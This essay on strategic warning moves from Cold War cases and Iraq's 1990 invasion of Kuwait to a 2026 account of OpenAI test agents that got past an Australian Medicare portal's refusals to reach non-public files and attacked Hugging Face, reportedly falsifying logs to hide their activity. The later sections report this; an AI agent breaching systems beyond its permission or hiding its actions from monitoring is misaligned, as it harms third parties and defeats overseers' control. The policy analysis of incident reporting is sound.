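Few leaders are that patient with false alarms. In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer argues that an official who acts on a wrong warning is visibly responsible for the consequences, while one who fails to act on a correct warning shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors. David Elazar, who lost his post as Israel's chief of staff in 1974, may be an exception to the second claim.

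If a leader feels the cost of responding ten times as heavily as the country does, *C* becomes 10 and his threshold rises to 50 percent. If he feels the extra weight only when no attack follows, the threshold is about 34 percent. Either way, he will rationally ignore many warnings that the country would want him to act on, because he is counting his own costs rather than the country's.

The threshold also rises when the response can't achieve much. If it would avert only 4 percent of the loss, a leader who weighed only the country's interests would need a probability of 50 percent before acting. At 2 percent, acting would never do more good than harm. Jimmy Carter was probably close to this position in December 1979, when he had no good way to keep the Soviets out of Afghanistan. A leader's inaction alone therefore doesn't show whether he was timid or had no useful options.

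The formula treats the decision as a single choice, but a leader can usually wait another day, as the NATO commander can in Brown and colleagues' model. As he waits, the share of the loss he can avert shrinks. According to the political scientist James Wirtz, whom Ikani cites, warnings bring diminishing returns after a certain point because too little time is left to mobilize. Golda Meir had passed that point by the time she received a warning she fully believed.

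A response may also change the chance of an attack. Mobilization can deter an enemy who is still undecided, or convince him that he must strike first. Stalin was cautious in 1941 because he feared the second outcome. He was disastrously wrong, but he could not have learned that from the formula alone.

Deciding whether to act on a warning is often easier for a business than for a government. The company in the Cipher Brief essay moved its people before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which cost little compared with defending a country and protected much of what the company stood to lose. The author rightly presents this as evidence that organizations can act on warnings, but governments had a much harder decision to make.

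### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq ended its war with Iran in 1988 heavily in debt. In July 1990 its president, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of producing too much oil and driving down its price. Iraq also accused Kuwait of stealing oil from the Rumaylah field on their border, and complained that Kuwait still counted its wartime aid to Iraq as debt. Al-Monitor (2015) describes a crisis that came with "little or no warning," then reports that the CIA immediately saw Saddam massing his Republican Guard on the border. By 25 July he had mobilized more than 100,000 troops. On 2 August they invaded Kuwait and quickly took the whole country.

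Charles Allen was then the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a position Stansfield Turner had created in 1978. Mitzel (1997) reports in *When Will We Listen?* that Allen concluded a week before the invasion that Iraq would attack. Allen told Mitzel that the Iraqi force was much larger than a limited seizure of the oil field would have required. He relied mainly on satellite pictures and troop numbers, and little on Saddam's speeches.

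Pat Lang, the senior officer for the Middle East at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), also gave warnings. Shellum's *A Chronology of Defense Intelligence in the Gulf War* (1997), the agency's history of the period, includes them alongside the agency's more cautious published judgments. The table draws on the Federation of American Scientists' online copy.

| Date | Warnings | What DIA published |
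|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Lang tells his director that the Iraqi activity is "not a rehearsal," and the message goes on to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Iraq is unlikely to use significant force, though small incursions are possible |
| 24–25 July | DIA tells policy officials that Iraq has enough troops in place to achieve its goals | Iraq is unlikely to use force but could occupy all of Kuwait in five days |
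| 27 July | Lang and other analysts tell Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq is going to invade | Tensions are subsiding, and Kuwait will probably give Saddam most of what he wants |
| 30–31 July | Lang writes that Saddam is not bluffing and could also take Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province | Some military action is likely if Kuwait stands firm |
| 1 August | DIA and US Central Command, which was responsible for the region, warn that an invasion is imminent | |

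These warnings reached senior officials. An Air Force chronology on GulfLINK (1996) records that intelligence officials warned the Bush administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade. On 31 July, the head of Central Command briefed Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on deployment options. Senators on the intelligence committee had asked a DIA analyst what would indicate an invasion, and he replied that the indicators had already appeared.

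Most senior officials still thought Saddam was bluffing. Richard Haass, the top Middle East specialist on the National Security Council staff, recalls that he and most of his colleagues saw the troops as gunboat diplomacy, meant to frighten Kuwait into cutting its oil production (Haass 2015). King Hussein of Jordan and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt were still assuring Washington of this on 31 July. According to Mitzel, Allen could not persuade Bush's advisers to stop relying on their assurances. Nearly everyone believed that one Arab state would not invade another.

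The belief that Saddam was bluffing was hard to dislodge because a bluff also requires troops, so each new division on the border fit both a bluff and an attack. Lang argued that Saddam had sent far more than a bluff would need: "Then there is only one answer: he intends to use it." According to *The Commanders*, Bob Woodward's book on the Pentagon, Powell treated this as Lang's personal assessment because it contained no new hard information. Powell also noticed that the Iraqis did not yet have enough communications equipment and munitions for an attack, or aircraft in position to support one. These doubts were reasonable, but Saddam could add the missing items late.

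The warners also had to contend with their own agencies, because an official who read both Allen's warning and the agencies' regular reports could choose the one he preferred. Davis (2002) lists Kuwait among the failures to warn, because CIA analysts had repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its last war, and seldom examined the assumption. Pollack's *The Threatening Storm* describes him as one of only three CIA analysts who predicted the invasion. Robert Gates later told Congress that the agencies had badly misread Iraq's intentions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn’t Know*.

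Bush had options between war and doing nothing. On 25 July State Department officials urged the Pentagon to move the aircraft carrier *Independence* from the Indian Ocean to the mouth of the Persian Gulf, Time reports. That day the American ambassador in Baghdad, April Glaspie, told Saddam that Washington had little to say about Arab border disputes. A cable to American ambassadors the day before had opposed the use of force but took "no position" on the dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The United States did send tanker aircraft for an exercise with the United Arab Emirates. The *Independence* was in range of the Iraqi forces by 6 August, four days after the invasion.

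Moving the carrier earlier and threatening Saddam more plainly would have required little of the United States. If either had even a small chance of deterring him, a leader who took Allen half seriously should have done both. Nobody knows whether they would have worked. Several allies were afraid that Washington would overreact, and Kuwait, which had the most to lose, was not asking for more. On 26 July it took some of its own troops off alert because it expected the oil negotiations to succeed.

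Bush had the authority to respond but no clear duty to, because no treaty obliged him to defend Kuwait. Kuwait's rulers had both the authority and the duty. Lang gave their ambassador an unequivocal warning on the 27th, but they had relaxed the day before, and DIA was telling its American readers at the time that tensions were easing.

### The cases compared

In the table, Cuba and Israel each appear twice, because the same leaders responded very differently once the evidence improved.

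| Case | Recipient named | Warning received | Warning believed | Authority held | Response available | Decision made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, November 1950 | No single person | In part | As a possibility | Truman and MacArthur | Halt and prepare defenses | MacArthur advanced |
| Cuba, August 1962 | Kennedy | Yes, from McCone | By few others | Kennedy | Closer reconnaissance, threats | Studies and a public promise, but limited U-2 flights |
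| Cuba, October 1962 | Kennedy | Yes | Yes | Kennedy | Several | Quarantine |
| Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | Johnson | Yes, hours before | No | Johnson, for American action | Protest | None before the invasion |
| Israel, 5 October 1973 | Meir and her ministers | In part | No, on official advice | Meir and the cabinet | Full mobilization | Alert for the standing army only |
| Israel, 6 October 1973 | Meir | Yes | Yes | Meir, in practice | Mobilization, but too late to be complete | Call-up without a first strike |
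| American alert, October 1973 | Nixon | Perhaps, through Haig | Advisers disagreed | Schlesinger for the alert, Nixon for the reply | Alert or diplomacy | Advisers chose both |
| Afghanistan, December 1979 | Carter and senior officials | Yes | For a smaller operation | Carter | Little that could stop it | Publicity, protests and plans for aid |
| Missile alarms, 1979–80 | Carter | No | No, correctly | Carter | Launch on warning | None needed |
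| Kuwait, July 1990 | Several officials | Yes | By few | Bush, for American forces | Carrier and a clear threat | Tankers and a mild cable |

Kuwait supports Betts better than any other case in the table, since officials had early warnings and easy ways to respond but did very little. Korea supports him in part, because MacArthur knew that Chinese divisions were in the field and advanced anyway, though the estimates he received were much too low. Johnson's disbelief in 1968 fits too, but it had few military consequences for the United States.

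Israel on 5 October 1973 does not fit Betts's claim well, though it is often treated as a classic case of leaders ignoring a warning. Meir and Dayan believed their intelligence chief, who told them war was unlikely. In September 1962 the American agencies agreed on an estimate that was wrong, so Kennedy would have had to overrule them to be right. Before the invasion of Afghanistan, most analysts underestimated it as much as Carter did. Betts's publisher describes the warnings before the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars as "unmistakable." That word is too strong for the warnings of the Chinese attack in November 1950, and for those Meir had before Marwan's message.

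The October 1973 alert and the missile alarms cannot be used to test the claim, because no attack followed. NATO was never attacked either, so its slow procedures were never tested in the way Betts feared.

The paired rows favor Levite and Dahl. Kennedy had doubtful evidence in August and photographs in October. Meir had an ambiguous build-up on Friday and a warning that named the day on Saturday. Both acted within a week of getting the better evidence. Neither had become braver or wiser in the meantime, though other things had changed, since Kennedy had made a public promise between August and October.

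Grabo seems to have thought that officials rarely ignore an unequivocal warning outright. She was usually quicker to blame the message than the policymaker who missed it. The cases of Kennedy and Meir support her view. Stalin's case contradicts it, and so does that of the Kuwaitis, unless DIA's softer published reports made Lang's warning equivocal. The problem with her standard, as Colby had seen, is that warnings tend to become unequivocal only when there is little time left.

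In most of these cases the agencies saw the troops, ships or aircraft. They and the leaders they served then misjudged what the other side meant to do, usually because they would have considered the attack a mistake themselves. James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, later wrote that nobody had believed Saddam would attack because "no realistic calculation of his interests" could have foreseen it. Wohlstetter's followers would call this shared error of judgment a problem of detection, while Betts's would call it one of decision.

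### The attacks that never came

All of this evidence comes from a biased sample. Scholars study Pearl Harbor, Korea and Kuwait because the attacks happened, and when they search the files they nearly always find warnings. To judge whether a leader should have acted, they would also need to know how often similar warnings came and no attack followed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 military build-ups look threatening and 10 end in attack. Analysts issue warnings before 9 of the 10 attacks, and also in 45 of the 90 cases where no attack comes. A historian who studies only the attacks will find that leaders had warning 90 percent of the time. But only 9 of the 54 warnings precede an attack, so a leader who receives one faces about a 17 percent chance of attack. He should act if his threshold for acting is 5 percent and wait if it is 50 percent, but he cannot work out which to do from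 the historian's 90 percent.

Mitzel argues from Saddam's speeches and the Iraqi press that officials should have regarded the invasion of Kuwait as nearly certain by 17 July, but hindsight makes this evidence look clearer than it was. In the letter Mitzel quotes, Iraq accused the United Arab Emirates of many of the same offenses as Kuwait, yet it did not invade the Emirates. The harsher language about Kuwait might have justified worry, but not near certainty two weeks before the invasion, when Saddam was still demanding money and oil cuts that Kuwait might have granted.

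Mitzel contrasts the failure of 1990 with Britain's success in 1961, when Iraq claimed Kuwait and British forces arrived before it could invade. According to *UK Indications and Warning*, Iraqi rhetoric meant that the British government did not dare rule out an invasion. But some historians doubt that Iraq was preparing to attack, so the British may have prevented a war or responded to a false alarm.

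Dahl's study of failed plots partly corrects the bias but has another. Authorities who had precise evidence of a plot can usually show that they stopped it, but if a vague warning leads a government to reinforce a border and the enemy quietly gives up, nobody may ever find out. His finding that precise warnings work better could therefore partly reflect which successes leave a record.

### Bringing policymakers into the work

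Douglas MacEachin, who had asked for the first Alert Memorandum on Afghanistan, ran CIA analysis from 1993 to 1995. He concluded from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that analysts should name the assumptions, or "linchpins," that each forecast depended on and the developments that would overturn it. Had they done so before the invasion, an official would have seen that the reassuring forecast depended on Iraq's need for a long recovery, and could have asked what evidence supported that assumption.

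Jack Davis, the CIA scholar who wrote about Kent and Kendall, thought that better analysis would not be enough. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he concluded from the public record that intelligence officers had given strategic warning, and that officials had received and believed it but had not paid for adequate protection. Davis (2003) reports that some observers called this "inconvenient warning," meaning that officials accepted the danger but were not fully committed to a conclusion they had not reached themselves.

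Davis proposed to make strategic warning the work of the whole government. Policymakers would help decide which dangers to study, what methods to use and what indicators to watch. Analysts would examine possible responses as well as threats, but policymakers would still recommend and choose the response. When the indicators showed that a danger had grown, policymakers would recognize their own reasoning in the warning. Davis also wanted to judge warning by how much damage the country avoided, which matters more than whether anyone predicted the date. A prepared country may do better in a surprise attack than an unprepared country that expects one.

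Davis's model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence officers agree on assessments together. He admitted that he might be romanticizing it. He knew that officials could bend the analysis, citing Vietnam and Central America, but he expected senior leaders to forbid it. His paper is dated January 2003. Two months later, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it did not have, and the British committee had shared the mistake. Officials had been closely involved in that warning and had acted on it. Davis's plan would probably make leaders more willing to respond to warnings, but it could not ensure that the warnings were correct.

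Ikani proposes a better way to describe such mixed results. She rates a warning separately on the quality of its analysis, how well it was communicated within the organization, and how receptive decision-makers were. Each rating has five levels, from full success to complete failure. By her definitions, the analysis before Iraq invaded Kuwait was probably a moderate success, since the agencies saw the force but often misread its purpose. Communication was close to a success, because the main warnings reached senior officials days before the invasion. The political response was a significant failure, a category that includes limited action caused by bias or unclear responsibility.

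This is more informative than arguing over whether Kuwait was an intelligence failure, but the political scale can give the same lowest rating to a government that has no options and one that does not understand the warning. Carter in December 1979 might then receive the same rating as a president who had never read the memorandum. Rating the available response separately, as the table of cases does, would help.

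Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a success, although they did not prevent the invasion. By her standard, a warning fully succeeds when leaders accept it in time and understand that they are responsible for considering a response. The Cipher Brief essay judges the same case more harshly, because the strongest sanctions and most of the weapons came only after the invasion. It proposes that each organization name, by title, someone who must turn warnings into preventive action, and measure that person's performance at it. That could work in a company, where a chief executive can dismiss the person who fails. In the Cold War cases, the person with enough authority was usually a president or prime minister, whose performance only voters, legislators or a later inquiry could judge.

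## OpenAI's agents and the Australian Medicare portal, 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opened non-public files on an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI found out in August and told the government in September. Nobody had agreed beforehand who should tell whom. The agent did little harm. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, which trace the news from the company to the prime minister's office, at times to the minute.

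### The breach

OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. It had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses the released documents to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program run by the agency Services Australia. The agent got past the portal's restrictions between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

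The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had kept refusing the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer."

Nobody noticed the intrusion for almost eight weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia could have closed the portal that morning if its monitoring had caught the intrusion, and that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the monitoring had missed it. OpenAI could have stopped the test, but its staff discovered the intrusion only when they reviewed old records.

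### What OpenAI knew in August

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. The breach led OpenAI to begin searching billions of training and test runs for similar behavior. Its security team had logged the Medicare incident by 12 August, Australian time. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives the date as 11 August, possibly because it uses California time.

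OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify the government, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. No law or contract therefore seems to have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency also had no legal authority to make outside companies share information about breaches involving the Medicare numbers and other credentials it issues, though those breaches are of a different kind from this one.

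OpenAI had several chances to disclose the Australian breach sooner. On 26 August, two weeks after logging it, the company published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article the site compiled partly with AI, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, early in September, about a week before the notice. Altman could easily have mentioned the breach then, unless he still had not heard about it three weeks after his own company logged it.

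Two members of the US Congress had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, though their letter did not oblige the company to answer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that one of the two, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer their questions.

### The email and the nine days after it

At 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, 10 September, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" in the portal. The team explained that an OpenAI model had found and used it, listed what the model had read, and offered a briefing. The email went to an inbox for security reports from the public, and staff checked that inbox once a day.

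The address was a reasonable choice, because the cybersecurity team that read the inbox could fix the portal. But the email reported both a flaw in a government server and a break-in to that server by an AI system, against its developer's intentions. The team was badly placed to ask how OpenAI trained its models or whether other agencies were at risk. The email did not go to a minister, to the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) or to the government's AI Safety Institute.

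Staff opened it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, about 36 hours after it arrived, and began checking the claim on Monday. On Tuesday, 15 September, they confirmed the flaw and rated the incident "low" in impact. They informed the Signals Directorate at 5:26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

After that, more senior people learned of the breach every day or two. The agency briefed advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, on Thursday, and she held a formal meeting about it on Friday. She was told in a written submission that day that the breach had no regulatory implications. Her staff told the prime minister's office on Saturday, 19 September, nine days after the email. One of them also texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised." He had not, because his team had concentrated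 on verifying and fixing the problem.

Each recipient could do something the previous one could not. Services Australia closed the portal, and the Signals Directorate questioned OpenAI and helped with the forensic investigation. Gallagher asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. Albanese complained to Altman, in person or through officials, set up a taskforce, and announced the breach in New York on 23 September. But nobody in the Australian government could order OpenAI to change how it trained or tested its models.

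The officials also worried about publicity. On the 18th, after OpenAI had disclosed six incidents elsewhere, the security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about this one without the government's consent. Kennedy had kept the missiles in Cuba secret for six days for a similar reason, but he used the time to choose a response, whereas here the portal was already closed.

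### OpenAI's reasons and the government's complaint

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, likewise told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was searching around 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and that it had notified over 100 organizations worldwide.

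Early reports can also be wrong. In September, Marles said the agents' contacts with three other Australian bodies, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, appeared to be normal and to involve only public information. The state's premier later said an agent had got into a research database at the bureau.

But OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the security flaw in its portal without a complete account. Kwon conceded this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him telling the inquiry that the company's response was "not good enough" and that it had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information." The head of the Mossad gave a similar reason in 1973 for not telling Golda Meir more before the war. He said that nobody wanted to bring her an incomplete report.

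Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and that the way it did so was unacceptable. In November the government repeated that "the disclosure was inadequate."

He was right about the delay. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had logged the incident, with a flaw that anyone else might have found. HeadTopics reported that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, claimed attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability within about 10 hours, compared with two and a half years in the past. Even if Burke exaggerated, a month was a long time to leave the flaw exposed.

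His complaint about the method is fair too, but using a better address would have saved at most part of nine days. Services Australia spent four of those days checking the facts before telling anyone else, as OpenAI had done for a month. The agency's own record on notification was also poor. According to iTnews, an audit found that it had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after becoming aware of them.

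Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. A company that found such a breach and did not disclose it would have avoided the apology and the inquiry. By 29 September, Albanese was saying that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the disclosure, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

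### The Hugging Face breach

In the July case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. Fortune (2026) treated it as one of the report's main revelations that OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing until a week after they did it.

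According to Fortune, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such an incident. Once OpenAI had traced the attack, it had the authority and the means to respond, because the agents, the test and the training were its own. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. No official had ordered the pause. Hugging Face could secure its own systems and publish what it knew, much as Services Australia could two months later, but it could not stop OpenAI's training.

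### Three delays

The two cases can be compared by dividing the time between the breach and the response into three parts. The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare portal.

| Delay | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| From event to detection | 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | At most 5 days for Hugging Face; 7 to 9 days for OpenAI to identify its agents |
| From detection to notice | 29 days (12 August to 10 September), and 36 hours more before anyone read the email | Less than 5 days, from Hugging Face's detection to its public disclosure |
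| From notice to decision | Between 5 and 6 days to close the portal; 61 days for the government to accept a review's recommendations | 4 days for OpenAI to start containing its agents; at most 33 days to pause some training |

Albanese focused on the 29 days, but 54 of the 88 days between the breach and the portal's closure passed before anyone knew there was something to report. If a law had required notice within two days of detection, and Services Australia had responded as quickly as it did, the portal would still have stayed open until about 20 August. Closing it earlier would have required someone to be watching the agent in June, and only OpenAI had the full record of what it was doing. Governments depend on developers to search such records. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of its own records and found no similar case in Australia, but outsiders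 cannot easily confirm this.

Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this let the company notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae. If that is accurate, OpenAI has cut the second delay from 29 days to two, though this is only one case and the company's own account.

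The third delay depends on what counts as the decision. Closing the portal took less than a week and needed no minister, but deciding what to require of AI companies took longer. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them, including that officials should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting," look at legal protection for companies that report early, and explore a criminal offense of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Another recommendation, to clarify when agencies must escalate an incident, suggests that the reviewers saw a problem in the four days Services Australia took to tell the Signals Directorate.

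The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the review's account of who was at fault is still secret. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations created no reporting duty and set no start date. Albanese planned to introduce legislation in 2027. It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no laws, but the federal police had told parliament only that they had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

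### A report, not a warning

OpenAI's email described a breach that had ended 83 days earlier. That was too late for strategic or even tactical warning, let alone the early notice that Colby wanted from an Alert Memorandum. By 10 September, Services Australia could only prevent someone else from using the same flaw.

The case also had no adversary in the Cold War sense. The agent was trying to finish a research task, and closing the portal could neither deter nor provoke it. Cold War intelligence agencies sometimes slanted their reports to suit the people they served, but they were not responsible for the Soviet missiles they warned about. OpenAI had to report damage its own system had caused, and it had a commercial interest in when and how the news came out.

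The June breach could still have served as a warning to OpenAI. It happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and in both cases an OpenAI agent under test entered another organization's systems without permission, to get what it needed for its task. If OpenAI had been watching the agent on 18 June, it would have had reason to tighten its controls before the larger attack. It is hard to say whether it would have done so. OpenAI did pause some training in August, but only after hundreds of its agents had attacked another company and that company had disclosed the attack publicly.

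## Who must be told of AI dangers and who must act

OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, although no law seems to have required this. By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents, and New York's would take effect on 1 January. These laws set out in some detail who must report, to whom and how fast, but they say much less about what the recipient must do.

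### The arrangements in December 2026

California and New York regulate *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

The US government has added three looser arrangements: a voluntary accord with six companies, a planned incident channel with China, and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. (In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence.")

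The table draws on the text of the AI Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and a close summary of New York's RAISE Act by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Recipient's powers | Must it respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Demand information, test models, require changes or withdrawal, fine | No |
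| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or a similar agency for 24-hour notices | Review and forward reports; the attorney general can seek fines | It must review the report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | DIGIT, a new state office; police or a similar agency for 24-hour notices | Review and forward reports, make rules; the attorney general can seek fines | It must review the report |
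| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No legal trigger | No legal deadline | Outside auditors and board committees | Those the company gives them | Not by law |
| US–China channel (in development) | Each government | Serious AI incident, undefined | "Promptly" | The other government | Its own national powers | Not settled |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody yet; it is reviewing how agencies learn of incidents | Not settled | Not settled | The force, which reports to the President | Not stated | No |

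The Commission has the strongest powers in the table. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model they suspect poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. It resembles William Colby's Alert Memorandum, though that comparison is an inference. Neither obliges decision-makers to act, and under the AI Act the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

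California's emergency office must review each report from a developer. The law permits but does not require the office to forward the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, although CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor would see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. Nobody in this chain has to reply or decide anything. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, makes misleading statements or breaks its own safety rules. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

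SB 53 creates one duty to respond to warnings, and it falls on developers. A large developer must give employees who work on the risk of critical incidents an anonymous way to report a serious danger. It must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done, and share such disclosures with its directors and officers every quarter. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law also protects employees who report that a company has broken SB 53 itself. A developer that warns the state has no similar right to hear what happened as a result.

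New York's law is stricter about time. Its 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe that one has. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can also make rules, including rules about what a developer must disclose after an incident. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois will add independent audits in 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

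### What counts as an incident

The deadlines matter only if something counts as a critical safety incident. In California that means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
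- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's definitions are very similar.

SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because it hurt nobody and the agent got past a website's restrictions rather than deceiving OpenAI. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents reportedly falsified logs to hide what they were doing. OpenAI might have had to report that if the logs were part of its own monitoring. If OpenAI did report it, the public couldn't find out by requesting the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

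Neither state's reporting rules require a developer to tell the organization whose systems its model has entered. OpenAI could have met a 72-hour deadline in New York without telling Services Australia.

A dangerous ability that has not yet hurt anyone does not count as a critical incident. Large developers must also send both states regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are closer to strategic warning than the incident reports are, but neither state has to respond to the summaries, and California's law lets a developer propose a schedule other than the usual three months.

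Congress could change or override these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill requiring incident reports within 15 days failed after the White House told the state senate in February that it was "categorically opposed". The original version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

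### Washington's new recipients

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and other failures and suggest how the government could respond better, partly under powers it already has. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, which would make the report due at the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has not said what powers the force will have.

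Like Stansfield Turner in 1979, Clayton leads the intelligence agencies and advises the President. The force also reports to the President and his chief of staff, so a warning that reached Clayton could quickly reach someone with authority. But Clayton also has to keep the United States ahead, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He is supposed to coordinate the policy, which puts him closer to it than Sherman Kent thought an intelligence officer should be.

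The force's leaders also include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The accord that Trump and the six companies signed five days earlier is weaker still and is not legally binding. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

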